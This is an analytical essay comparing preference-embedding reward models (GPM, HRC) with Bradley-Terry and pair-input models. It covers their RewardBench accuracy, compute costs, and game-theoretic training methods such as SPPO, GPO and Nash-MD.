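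The Llama results don't fit this explanation neatly, because Llama's Bradley-Terry score barely changed. Perhaps the smaller model is more sensitive to temperature, or the first Gemma run went badly. One run per setting isn't enough to tell which.

### No lead for the GPM on the harder test

Huang and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench 2. Their percentages and the domain sizes show how many of the 1,865 prompts each model got right, so the table also compares each model's count with that of the Bradley-Terry model built on the same base model.

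| Model | Gemma-2B average | Gemma-2B, extra prompts right | Llama-3.1-8B average | Llama-3.1-8B, extra prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | | 70.10 | |
| GPM, 2 coordinates | 55.32 | −27 | 70.08 | +16 |
| GPM, 4 coordinates | 56.40 | −5 | 69.69 | +12 |
| HRC, 2 coordinates and a reward | 57.63 | +33 | 70.95 | +32 |
| HRC, 4 coordinates and a reward | 57.12 | +22 | 70.67 | +29 |

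The plain GPM has no advantage over the Bradley-Terry model here. Three of its four averages are lower, and it gains fewer correct answers on Llama than it loses on Gemma.

HRC does better than Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons. If two models differ on one prompt in ten, with one right and the other wrong, the difference in their totals has a standard error of about 14 prompts, so a lead of 32 is probably not just luck in the choice of prompts. The averages are less reliable because ties, instruction following and mathematics make up half of the final score but only 24% of the prompts. Under the same assumption, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.9 points, slightly more than HRC's 0.85-point lead on Llama.

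HRC leads on Ties by only one or two prompts. That difference is too small to show that it handles equally good answers better, though Huang and colleagues emphasise the score as evidence of this. On Llama, HRC got 76 prompts right, while the Bradley-Terry model and the four-coordinate GPM each got 75. On Gemma, it got 40, against 38 for Bradley-Terry and 39 for the better GPM. The reported scores are all exact fractions of 102, the number of Ties prompts, so Huang and colleagues appear to have counted correct rankings and left out the part of the official score that compares the gaps.

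They also write that HRC dominates in complex reasoning, but they base this on factuality. In mathematics, no HRC model beat the Bradley-Terry model on the same base. On Llama, the two-coordinate HRC model got 110 of the 183 problems right, and the Bradley-Terry model got 118. HRC's real gains on Llama were in factuality (18 more prompts) and focus (19 more).

These differences are small compared with those between other 8-billion-parameter models. On the leaderboard that Malik and colleagues published, Skywork's own scalar model on Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.1, and its successor on the same base scored 84.1. Without Ties, where the scoring differs, the two average 72.9 and 84.7 over the other five domains, compared with 70.2 for the best HRC and 69.4 for its Bradley-Terry baseline. Better data and training improved Skywork's model by about 12 points without a change of base model, whereas changing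 the output layer gained less than one point.

### What could explain the remaining gains?

On the first RewardBench, GPMs still lead by about a point after the baseline improves, and HRC leads by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Cycles in the test can't explain either lead.

Part of the published lead comes from choosing the best model after seeing the scores. Zhang and colleagues trained four sizes of GPM per base model, compared their RewardBench scores, and quoted the gain for the best one. Averaging the four sizes instead reduces the lead from 7.44 to 6.16 points on Gemma and from 1.34 to 1.12 on Llama. The best size also varies, from six coordinates for Gemma to eight for Llama, and in the second set of runs two coordinates beat four on both.

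Their ablations show roughly how much scores vary. They cover four sizes, each with and without the gate and with and without the unit length, which makes 16 GPMs per base model. The averages range from 80.18% to 82.29% for Gemma and from 90.18% to 91.90% for Llama, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for both. Even if four settings were equally good, the best of their four scores would be expected to beat the average by about 0.6 points. Three of the 16 Llama GPMs scored below the Bradley-Terry model.

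Some of the spread may reflect real differences between the settings, but results also vary when the settings are identical. For the two-coordinate Gemma GPM, the Chat score rose by almost 6 points between the two teams' runs, while the Chat Hard score fell by 3. Neither team's accuracy tables include error bars or results for repeated runs. A one-point gap between single runs is therefore hard to interpret, even when it exceeds the sampling error from the test prompts.

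Regularisation is another candidate. A Bradley-Terry model can always reduce its loss a little by pushing the rewards of an easy pair further apart. A GPM with unit-length embeddings can't raise its log-odds above 10, which may stop it from spending its capacity on pairs it already gets right. The ablations support this only in part:

- On Gemma, unit length doesn't explain the gain. The simplest GPM, with two coordinates, no gate and no normalisation, scored 80.98%, 6 points above the original Bradley-Terry baseline.
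- On Llama, removing normalisation while keeping the gate wiped out the GPM's lead over Bradley-Terry. That looks like a point in favour of regularisation, except that removing the gate as well brought nearly half of the lead back.

HRC's ablations on RewardBench 2 are similar. For each of four models, Huang and colleagues removed the gate, reward clipping and the unit-length constraint on embeddings one at a time. Nine of the 12 removals lowered the average score, by up to 1.14 points, and three raised it. The highest Llama score in their tables, 71.25, came from a version of HRC without unit-length embeddings. Huang and colleagues conclude that each component helps, but an effect that changes sign between two sizes of the same model is more likely to be small or noisy.

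HRC may also benefit from adding two scores. Its reward head and embedding head make somewhat different errors, so their sum can be more accurate than either alone, as in any small ensemble. Comparing HRC with a scalar model that has two reward heads, with the same temperature and clipping and over several runs, would show whether this effect is enough to explain HRC's gain. If the two models were equally accurate, the embedding head would have no advantage over a second reward head.

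The vectors could help even on a test without cycles. If some of the training choices don't fit a ranking, a scalar model has to distort its rewards to accommodate them, while a GPM can fit them and keep a cleaner ranking for everything else. This explanation is easy to test on a trained model. The test would replace the GPM's pairwise scores on each RewardBench 2 prompt with the ranking part alone, which is each response's average score against the others. If accuracy stayed the same, the GPM would have a good ranking and would not need the cyclic part of its scores on this benchmark. Showing that the cyclic part had kept the ranking cleaner during training would still require the GPM to beat a well-tuned scalar model repeatedly.

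### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Higher reward model accuracy is useful only if it leads to better responses, and for the first RewardBench this link is weak. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark, reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top models and the results of training with them. The Llama models in the comparison above scored 90% to 92%, which would have put them near the top of the 2024 RewardBench leaderboard.

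RewardBench 2 appears to be a better guide, at least for some uses. Malik and colleagues found that its scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, which makes sense because the benchmark's task of picking the best of four responses is a small version of the same thing. For reinforcement learning, they call the score helpful but warn against choosing a reward model just because it tops the leaderboard. The policy can turn out much worse if the reward model comes from a different family of language models.

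That warning applies to the experiments with GPM and HRC. Both teams trained Llama policies using preference models built on Gemma-2B, and the Gemma models had the larger gains in accuracy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Leaving out the KL penalty, the direction in which reinforcement learning changes a policy is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

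where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's own responses. If all of those responses get nearly the same reward, $r(y)-\bar r$ is close to zero and the policy hardly moves. The paper proves that when the reward varies little across the initial policy's responses, both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly.

A reward model can be accurate and still give rewards that vary too little to train a policy. For example, a model that always prefers GPT-4-Turbo's answer to Alpaca's, but gives every competent answer the same reward, would do very well on RewardBench's Chat category. Yet a policy that already writes competent answers could learn nothing from it. A less accurate model that gave those answers different rewards, and ranked them correctly more often than not, could train that policy better. The variance also depends on which responses the policy writes, so the best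 reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. A benchmark with fixed responses can't detect this, whether the model being tested outputs a scalar or a vector.

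## How do preference embeddings compare with models that read both responses together?

Pair-input preference models can also represent cycles, which makes them a stronger alternative to the GPM than scalar reward models are. Developers who only need to represent cycles could use a pair-input model instead of embeddings. *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, gives other reasons to avoid pair-input models: comparing many responses takes too many runs, the result depends on which response comes first, and every team picks its own prompt template and output layer.

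### From a small classifier to judges that reason

PairRM comes from *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), a system that ranks the outputs of several language models and fuses them into one answer. Its ranker gives each of two candidates a score that holds only for that pairing. The ranker's confidence that $y_i$ is better than $y_j$ is

$$s_{ij}=s^{i}_{(i,j)}-s^{j}_{(i,j)}.$$

When a model reads both responses together and scores each one, the difference between the scores resembles a difference of two rewards, but a response's score can change with the response it is compared to. A might get 3 against B's 2 but only 1 against C's 2. The A–B and B–C differences therefore need not sum to the A–C difference, and the model can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

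PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, cite earlier work that used its verdicts to train a policy to a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0. (On that benchmark an AI judge compares the policy's answers with a reference model's, and the length control corrects for the judge's liking for longer answers.)

Dong and colleagues built their own pair-input model by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B. The prompt contains the context and two responses labelled A and B, and the model is trained to output the letter of the better one. If it gives the two letters probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the predicted probability that A is better is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, and the preference score is $\log(p_A/p_B)$. The model needs no new output layer because it chooses the letter by predicting the next token.

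More recent judges write out their reasoning before they choose. In *J1* (2025), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta used reinforcement learning to train one on pairs with a known winner, rewarding it when its reasoning ended in the right verdict. *IRPM*, which proposes a more efficient kind of judge, describes today's most accurate judges as usually comparing responses in pairs. A written verdict, however, gives little indication of how large the majority would be. A developer can sample several verdicts to estimate a preference score, but eight out of ten for A gives a score of 1.4, which is only a rough estimate.

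### What does reading both responses buy?

Suppose two programs are identical except for one comparison sign in line 12. A pair-input model can compare them, find the only difference and work out which version is right. An embedding model reads each program alone, without knowing that line 12 matters, so it has to notice the bug while judging everything else, then encode what it noticed in a few coordinates. A scalar reward model also reads each response alone, so comparing one with a pair-input model gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by reading responses separately.

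Dong and colleagues used RewardBench to compare preference embeddings with models that read both responses together. Both approaches used the same base model and training data. The averages in the last column weight the four categories equally.

| Llama-3-8B version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no preference training | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 70.7 |
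| Bradley-Terry | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Pair-input | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 87.1 |

Most of the pair-input model's lead comes from the reasoning category, where its error rate is 5.3%, against 13.6% for the Bradley-Terry model. Reading the responses side by side should help here, since the category pairs correct code and mathematics with incorrect versions. But some of the gain may come from the output layer, which the Bradley-Terry model had to learn from scratch while the pair-input model kept its existing one. The table also includes only one model of each kind.

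The GPM's gains are in different categories. On Llama-3.1-8B, the eight-coordinate GPM beat its Bradley-Terry baseline by 5 points in Chat and lost to it by 1 point in Reasoning. The pair-input model reduced its baseline's average error by about a sixth, and the best GPM reduced its baseline's by about a seventh. This similarity doesn't mean much, because the base models and training data were different. The data seem to matter more than the architecture here. Zhang and colleagues' scalar baseline scored 96.5% on Reasoning, higher than Dong and colleagues' pair-input model, so a model can learn to spot reasoning errors without seeing the correct version alongside.

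A proper comparison would train a GPM and a pair-input model from the same base model on the same pairs. No such test appears to have been published. Zhang and colleagues cite the faults of pair-input models as a reason for their model, but every accuracy table in their paper uses only Bradley-Terry models as the baseline. Huang and colleagues kept that baseline when they retrained the models and added their hybrid. The GPM's 100% accuracy on constructed cycles doesn't show an advantage over pair-input models, which could presumably learn those cycles too.

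Such a test could favor either approach, because a pair-input model's extra flexibility also makes its estimates noisier. Suppose the preferences among ten responses to one prompt follow a ranking, and a large number of labels is spread evenly over the 45 pairs. When majorities are close to even, the average squared error of the fitted scores is roughly proportional to the number of scores that can vary independently. That number is 9 for a scalar model and 45 for a model that treats every pair separately, so the second has five times the squared error, or about 2.2 times the typical error. For a GPM with two coordinates the number is 17, which makes its typical error about 1.4 times the scalar model's. The calculation exaggerates the disadvantage of real pair-input models, which use one network for all pairs. Still, it suggests that a small embedding could be a sensible compromise when labels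 are scarce.

### Position bias

Most language models process text from left to right, so a pair-input model can use the first response when processing the second, but can't use the second when processing the first. Swapping the two therefore changes the computation and can change which response the model ranks higher.

The effect is easy to measure. Let $z(A,B)$ be the log-odds that the model gives to the response shown first when A comes first and B second. Running the model in both orders separates the preference $s$ from the bias $b$:

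$$s=\frac{z(A,B)-z(B,A)}{2},\qquad b=\frac{z(A,B)+z(B,A)}{2}.$$

Suppose a pairwise model gives response A log-odds of 2 when A comes first, and gives response B log-odds of 0.5 when B comes first. The model picks the first response both times, with probabilities of 88% and 62%. The preference for A is half the difference between the log-odds, or 0.75, and the bias towards the first position is half their sum, or 1.25. The model's choice changes with the order whenever the bias is larger in magnitude than the preference.

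The share of verdicts that flip can be misleading because it depends on how close the responses are in quality as well as on the judge. The GPT-4-Turbo judge that often changed its verdicts on three chat models of similar quality would change far fewer on pairs where one response is clearly better.

Dong and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses in their training data, so the first response wins about half the time and the model isn't trained to favour either position overall. It can still favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others. Zhang and colleagues call the output of models trained this way "still highly asymmetric", though they don't report how large the asymmetry is. *J1* goes further by including a reward given only if the judge picks the right response in both orders.

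Other remedies apply after training. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023), a paper on ranking search results, queries the model in both orders and counts inconsistent verdicts as a tie. In the example above, this discards a modest but real preference for A. Averaging the scores from the two runs preserves that preference, giving a score of 0.75, or a 68% probability that A is better. Swapping the responses only flips the sign of the averaged score, so it is skew-symmetric, like a GPM score.

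The GPM's architecture ensures that its preference doesn't depend on the order of the two responses. A model that reads both responses together can achieve the same by running a second time with the order swapped, so position bias is mainly a matter of extra compute. A consistent preference can still be wrong, since a GPM that overrates long answers will overrate them in either order.

### Comparing 64 responses

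Comparing every pair among 64 responses to a prompt takes 64 runs of an embedding model, one per response. A model that reads both responses together needs one run for each of the $64\times63/2=2{,}016$ pairs, or 4,032 runs if it reads each pair in both orders.

Each of those runs is also longer. With a 200-token prompt and 500-token responses, the embedding model reads 44,800 tokens in total and the pair-input model reads 4.8 million, about 108 times as many. Storing the computation for the prompt and first response and reusing it for every opponent reduces the pair-input total to about 2 million. A judge that reasons in text also has to write its verdicts. If each takes 500 tokens, the judge writes 2 million tokens to compare responses that total 32,000 tokens.

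How much more compute a pair-input model needs than an embedding model depends heavily on the number of responses and the size of the models. With five responses per prompt, the pair-input model needs 20 runs to compare every pair in both orders, while the embedding model needs 5. With 64 responses, a pair-input model as small as PairRM could compare all 2,016 pairs in one order using less than three times the compute that an 8-billion-parameter embedding model needs for its 64 runs, though it might not be accurate enough.

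Often nobody needs every comparison. The table gives some cheaper schemes for 64 responses.

| Scheme | Comparisons | Pair-input runs, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 2,016 | 4,032 |
| Merge sort | up to 321 | up to 642 |
| Eight random opponents each | 256 | 512 |
| Knockout tournament | 63 | 126 |

A knockout finds a single winner in six rounds, using about twice as many runs as an embedding model. *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025), which introduces another judge that reasons before choosing, uses knockouts to select among many responses. However, one wrong verdict eliminates a response for good. If the judge picks the best response over any rival 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the best response wins all six rounds only 53% of the time. With 98% accuracy per comparison, it wins all six 89% of the time.

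Knockouts also make no use of a model's ability to express cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. Whichever response sits out the first match always wins, so the result depends on the draw. Sorting has a similar problem, because it saves comparisons by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

Comparing each response with random opponents avoids that assumption. A response's win rate against them estimates its average win rate against the whole group, which is well defined even if the preferences contain cycles. Eight opponents are enough to discard bad responses but not to rank the best few, because the standard error of a win rate near one half is about 17 percentage points. Xu and colleagues suggest a more efficient scheme for ranking chat models, which borrows from Swiss chess tournaments and matches models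 with opponents of similar strength.

*IRPM* trains a judge to score each answer on its own, using only comparisons as training data. During training, the judge writes several evaluations of the preferred answer and several of the other one, and the method compares the two groups to settle on a consistent standard. This avoids the quadratic number of comparisons needed to judge every pair, but because each answer gets a single score, the judge cannot express cyclic preferences.

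Embeddings have the clearest advantage when a method needs scores for every pair of responses. For example, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (Umer et al.) samples a group of responses for each prompt and computes a separate table of pairwise scores for each plane of the embedding. A model that reads both responses together could fill in one table, using a number of evaluations that grows quadratically with the group size, but it has no planes from which to compute the others.

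### What do developers report using?

Technical reports from 2025 describe a mixture of reward methods. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 lists rule-based checks, a language model that grades answers against a reference answer, and a scalar reward model trained on human preferences for tasks that have no reference. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and, for general tasks, a generative reward model with a rubric for each prompt. The method in Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 is the closest to using a pair-input model in the training loop. For open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 ranks its own responses by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics.

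None of these reports describes a preference embedding. This is only weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because the reports come from companies that publish their models' weights, and the developers of the leading closed models disclose much less about their reward models.

To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model, V3, read both responses in each pair and judge them four times, with the positions assigned at random, and averaged the results. DeepSeek then trained a scalar reward model on these labels and used it to supply the rewards during reinforcement learning. This limits the compute-heavy pairwise comparisons to a fixed dataset, but the scalar model can't reproduce any cycles in V3's judgments. A GPM trained on the same labels could, and it would still need only one run per response.

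## How can a policy be trained when no response has a score of its own?

Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, but a General Preference Model (GPM) only scores one response against another and gives neither a score of its own. A training method therefore has to specify what each response is compared with. Most methods for general preferences train the policy to produce responses that are preferred to those of another policy, often a copy of itself.

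### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe training as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the one whose response people prefer wins. The win rate of policy $\pi$ over policy $\pi'$ is

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

and the goal is the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

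Every policy wins half the time against itself, so no policy can guarantee winning more than half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy, called the von Neumann winner, wins at least half the time against any opponent. If both players use it, neither gains by switching, so they are at a Nash equilibrium.

In Condorcet's cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by a two-thirds majority, as in rock-paper-scissors. C beats A as often as it loses to B, so always answering C wins more than half the time against any policy that writes A more often than B. The same argument applies to the other two pairs, so the only policy that can't be beaten this way writes each response one third of the time.

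When preferences among three responses A, B and C form a cycle with unequal margins, the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. If A's majority over B grows, the policy produces C more often, even though preferences between C and the other two haven't changed.

Munos and colleagues argue that this target respects diverse preferences better than a scalar reward does. They imagine three groups of people of about equal size. One group prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, another $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the last $y_3$ to $y_2$, and each group is indifferent about everything else. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, $y_1$ gets the highest Bradley-Terry reward, and a policy that maximises reward writes only $y_1$. If the first group is slightly larger, the policy writes only $y_2$. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each response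 a probability close to one third.

The KL penalty weakens this contrast in practice. If the first group's share is one percentage point below a third, the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ differ by only about 0.02. With $\beta=0.1$, that difference changes the policy's odds between them by 22%, so the policy still writes both.

### What a deliberately random policy means for a user

When the von Neumann winner is a mixture of responses, the policy's answer to the same question varies by design. In Condorcet's cycle, whichever response a user receives, two-thirds of people would have preferred one particular alternative. The winner's guarantee applies to the average over many draws, not to any single answer.

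Language models already sample their words at random, so they can mix responses without modification. But developers often lower the sampling temperature to make a model more predictable, which undoes the mixture. A policy that always writes its most likely response gives only one of the responses in the cycle, and another is preferred to it two to one.

Mixing is harmless if the three responses differ only in tone, but harder to defend if they contain different legal advice, because two people with the same problem would get different advice for no reason anyone could give them.

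For many prompts, the policy doesn't need to mix different responses. Social choice theorists call a response that beats every other a Condorcet winner, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that when one exists, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. This holds even if preferences among the other responses form a cycle.

### Choosing the best of n when there is no best

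Best-of-$n$ sampling has the same problem, even though it involves no training. It keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, but if preferences among them form a cycle, every response loses to another, so none ranks highest.

One option is to sample several responses and keep the one with the highest average score against the others, but that average depends on how common each response is, as the split into a ranking and a remainder showed. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. If the policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, this method picks C from any large sample, because C beats the most common response.

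Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, compute the equilibrium instead. Their method, Best-of-Nash, draws $n$ responses and fills in a table of their pairwise win rates. It then uses a linear program to find the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over the responses, and samples the answer from it. In the example above, A, B and C each have a one-third chance of being chosen, however many copies of A are in the sample.

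Their preference model takes pairs of responses as input, but a GPM could fill in the same table with only $n$ runs. Embeddings also keep the mixture small if the game uses preference scores as payoffs. A response's average score against a mixture depends only on the mixture's average embedding, and in $2k$ coordinates any such average can be built from at most $2k+1$ of the responses. A GPM with two coordinates therefore needs a mixture of at most three responses.

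Hosseini and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by the duality gap,

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi)=2\Big(\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\succ\pi)-\tfrac12\Big),$$

which is 0 at the equilibrium and can't exceed 1. With enough samples, the gap of Best-of-Nash is at most $3\varepsilon C$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the typical error of the preference model, and $C$ measures how well the base policy covers the possible responses.

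The coverage term $C$ equals 1 divided by the probability of the rarest possible response, which makes the guarantee nearly useless for language models. With three equally likely responses and an error of five percentage points, the theorem requires 45 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.45, so the best challenger could still win up to 72.5% of the time. If each token in a 300-token response has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about $10^{-90}$, and rarer responses exist. The bound is then far above 1 and rules nothing out. Hosseini and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case, so the evidence for Best-of-Nash has to come from experiments.

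### Against a fixed opponent, a scalar reward is enough

Now suppose that the policy trains against an opponent $\mu$ that doesn't change. The average preference score of a response against that opponent is

$$r_\mu(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[s(y\succ y')\big].$$

This is an ordinary scalar reward, with one number per response. Zhang and colleagues start from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise reward with a KL penalty, and use $r_\mu$ as the reward.

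The preference model may contain any number of cycles, but averaging against a fixed opponent removes them before optimisation. This also holds for average win rates, and for both pair-input and embedding models. Cycles affect training only if the opponent changes, because the reward then changes too.

If preference scores are differences of scalar rewards, changing the opponent shifts every $r_\mu(y)$ by the same constant, so the optimum does not change. In every other case the opponent matters, even without a cycle. In the earlier example, 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. Against an opponent that writes all three equally often, B has an average preference score of 0.91 and A only 0.13, so the first round of training favours B. As the policy improves, C becomes rare. Once C makes up less than about 7% of the opponent's responses, A, which beats both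 other responses, has the higher average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted once, with every pair equally common, would still rank B first.

Munos and colleagues point out that a scalar reward model depends on the mix of responses in its training data, while a preference model essentially doesn't. A developer could retrain a scalar model on each new policy's responses, but that takes new labels. A GPM can supply a new reward for each new opponent without new labels, as long as its scores remain accurate for responses unlike those it was trained on.

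### Averaging scores and regressing on them

In self-play, the opponent is the current policy itself. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, and General Preference Optimization (GPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, both repeat the same round:

1. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the current policy $\pi_t$.
2. Compare every pair and average each response's results against the whole sample.
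3. Adjust the weights so that the log-probability of each response changes in proportion to its average.
4. Use the resulting policy as the opponent in the next round.

The third step is a regression. SPPO averages win probabilities and minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and one that wins more should gain. GPO replaces the win rate with the average preference score $\hat s$:

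$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\frac{\hat s(y\succ\pi_t)}{\beta}+\log Z\Big)^2.$$

The constant $\log Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require summing over all possible responses, so Zhang and colleagues set it to zero. They argue that late in training the policy is close to equilibrium, where all average scores are near zero and so is $\log Z$. Earlier in training, it can be large. If half the responses average +3 and half −3, with $\beta=1$, the true value is 2.3, and setting it to zero would make the target probabilities add up to about 10.

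If the regression fits perfectly and $\log Z$ is correct, GPO's update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\hat s(y\succ\pi_t)/\beta\big),$$

a rule known as multiplicative weights. It is also the standard RLHF solution, with the average score as the reward and the previous policy as the reference model. The penalty therefore limits each step but doesn't tie the policy to the original model. With a scalar reward in place of a GPM, three rounds of GPO would amount to one round of RLHF with $\beta$ divided by three.

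Zhang and colleagues also note that other algorithms can use the GPM's scores. Munos and colleagues update the policy by reinforcement learning, where the reward for a response is the probability that it beats one response sampled from an opponent.

### Log-odds and win rate can disagree

GPO and SPPO are similar, but they can favour different responses because GPO uses a response's average preference score and SPPO uses its average win probability. Suppose a response scores +8 against one opponent and −1 against another. Its average score is 3.5, and its win probabilities are 99.97% and 27%, which average 63%. A second response that scores +1 against both opponents has an average score of 1 but an average win probability of 73%. GPO therefore favours the first response, and SPPO favours the second.

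The same numbers apply to two policies compared with one fixed rival. One policy writes brilliant answers half the time and slightly poor ones otherwise, while the other's answers are always a little better than the rival's. In this version, the disagreement arises even when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which Munos and colleagues also show is possible.

GPO averages log-odds, so a response gains a lot from beating a weak response by a wide margin. A score of 8 counts twice as much as a score of 4, although the corresponding majorities are 99.97% and 98.2%. Telling those majorities apart takes a few hundred votes on the same pair, and preference data usually contain one. GPO therefore relies on score differences that the preference model has mostly extrapolated. The GPM caps its scores at 10, which at least limits the problem.

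The two methods also aim at different equilibria. Zhang and colleagues describe the game with win rates as payoffs but define the von Neumann winner using preference scores. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With win rates as payoffs, the equilibrium policy produces C 71% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. With log-odds as payoffs, it produces C 85% of the time. The two equilibria are the same whenever a single response beats all the others.

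### The average policy converges, but the last one may not

Zhang and colleagues prove that GPO approaches the equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, the duality gap, measured here in preference scores, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. (One line of the proof leaves a constant that wouldn't shrink, but this appears to be a slip in converting between scales, and the result survives it.) The theorem concerns the average policy

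$$\bar\pi_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t,$$

which picks one of the $T$ policies at random and lets it answer. Using it would mean keeping every version of the model. Developers deploy the last one.

The difference is large in a cycle. The table shows the results of exact multiplicative weights with $\beta=1$ on a cycle with 73% majorities, starting from a policy that slightly favours A.

| Policy | A | B | C |
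|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Round 4 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| Round 9 | 14% | 76% | 10% |
| Round 14 | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| Average of all 15 | 37% | 36% | 27% |

Each round favours whichever response beats the current favourite, so the policy cycles through the responses in growing swings. The best challenger wins 52% of the time against the average policy and 69% against the last one. More training makes this worse, because the policy ends up giving almost only one response at any given time.

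The theorem also assumes that the preference scores are bounded, that $\beta$ grows with $\sqrt T$, and that the model can fit the regression exactly. It treats the preference model's scores as correct, so it doesn't account for errors in them. Actual training is far from these conditions. Huang and colleagues, whose own method uses SPPO's regression, train for three rounds with five responses per prompt and set $\beta$ to 0.001. If $\eta$ is $1/\beta$, a response with a 75% win rate should gain 250 in log-probability. A 300-token response with a probability of one half for each token starts at −208, so its target would be a probability above 1. The training makes one pass at a low learning rate and presumably stops well short of such targets.

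The bound is also too loose to be of much use after three rounds. With the best step size, the leading terms in Huang and colleagues' proof limit a challenger's win rate against the average policy to about $1/2 + \sqrt{D/T}$, where $D$ is the challenger's KL divergence from the initial policy and $T$ is the number of rounds. For a challenger with a divergence of 10, training would need 4,000 rounds to bring this limit within five percentage points of one half. The methods may still improve a policy in three rounds, but the convergence theorem would not explain the improvement.

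### Making the last policy settle

Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm, Nash-MD, so that the last policy converges. Its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one,

$$\pi'(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-c}\,\mu(y)^{c},$$

where $\mu$ is the initial policy and $c$ sets its share. The blend pulls the policy back towards a fixed point, which damps the swings, and no past versions need storing. The policy converges to the equilibrium of a modified game, in which both players pay a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The proof covers only tabular policies, which have a separately adjustable probability for every response. A neural network has nothing of the kind, since changing its weights for one response changes many others.

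Optimistic methods damp the swings by replacing the latest average score $s_t$ in the update with $2s_t-s_{t-1}$, which extrapolates from the last two rounds. If C's advantage is shrinking, the policy moves less towards C. On the cycle in the table, the policy reaches 39%, 24% and 37% after fourteen rounds and keeps spiralling inwards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a different team from the GPM's, applied optimistic mirror descent to language models in 2025. Hosseini and colleagues use it at inference time as a substitute for their linear program. Their bound on the remaining error falls as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, and each round needs only arithmetic on a table.

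*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that, with a carefully chosen step size, the last policy of a mirror descent method converges at a rate that depends on how far the preferences are from additive. If they are close enough to additive, the error falls by a constant factor per round. The swings are therefore a problem mainly for strongly cyclic preferences, which are also the ones that would justify using a GPM.

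Multiplayer methods, such as Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (Wu et al., 2025), have the policy compete with several opponents at once. The opponents are fixed within each round, so averaging the preferences for a response over all of them still gives a scalar reward. Using several opponents instead of one affects how that reward changes between rounds, and a varied set can make it change less.

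### A schedule from ranking to cycle

Huang and colleagues change the preferences during training as well as the opponent. Their training method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), is SPPO with separate weights for the two parts of their hybrid model HRC, the reward difference $s_T$ and the GPM score $s_C$. The weights depend on the round $t$:

$$s_t=\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_T+\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_C.$$

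The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a model learns easy material before hard material. With a positive $\lambda$, the policy learns the general ranking first and the cycles later. As $t$ grows, both weights approach 1. Huang and colleagues prove that the average policy converges at the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate, because the schedule's error shrinks fast enough.

They train for only three rounds, however, with $\lambda=1$.

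| Round | Weight of the reward | Weight of the GPM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

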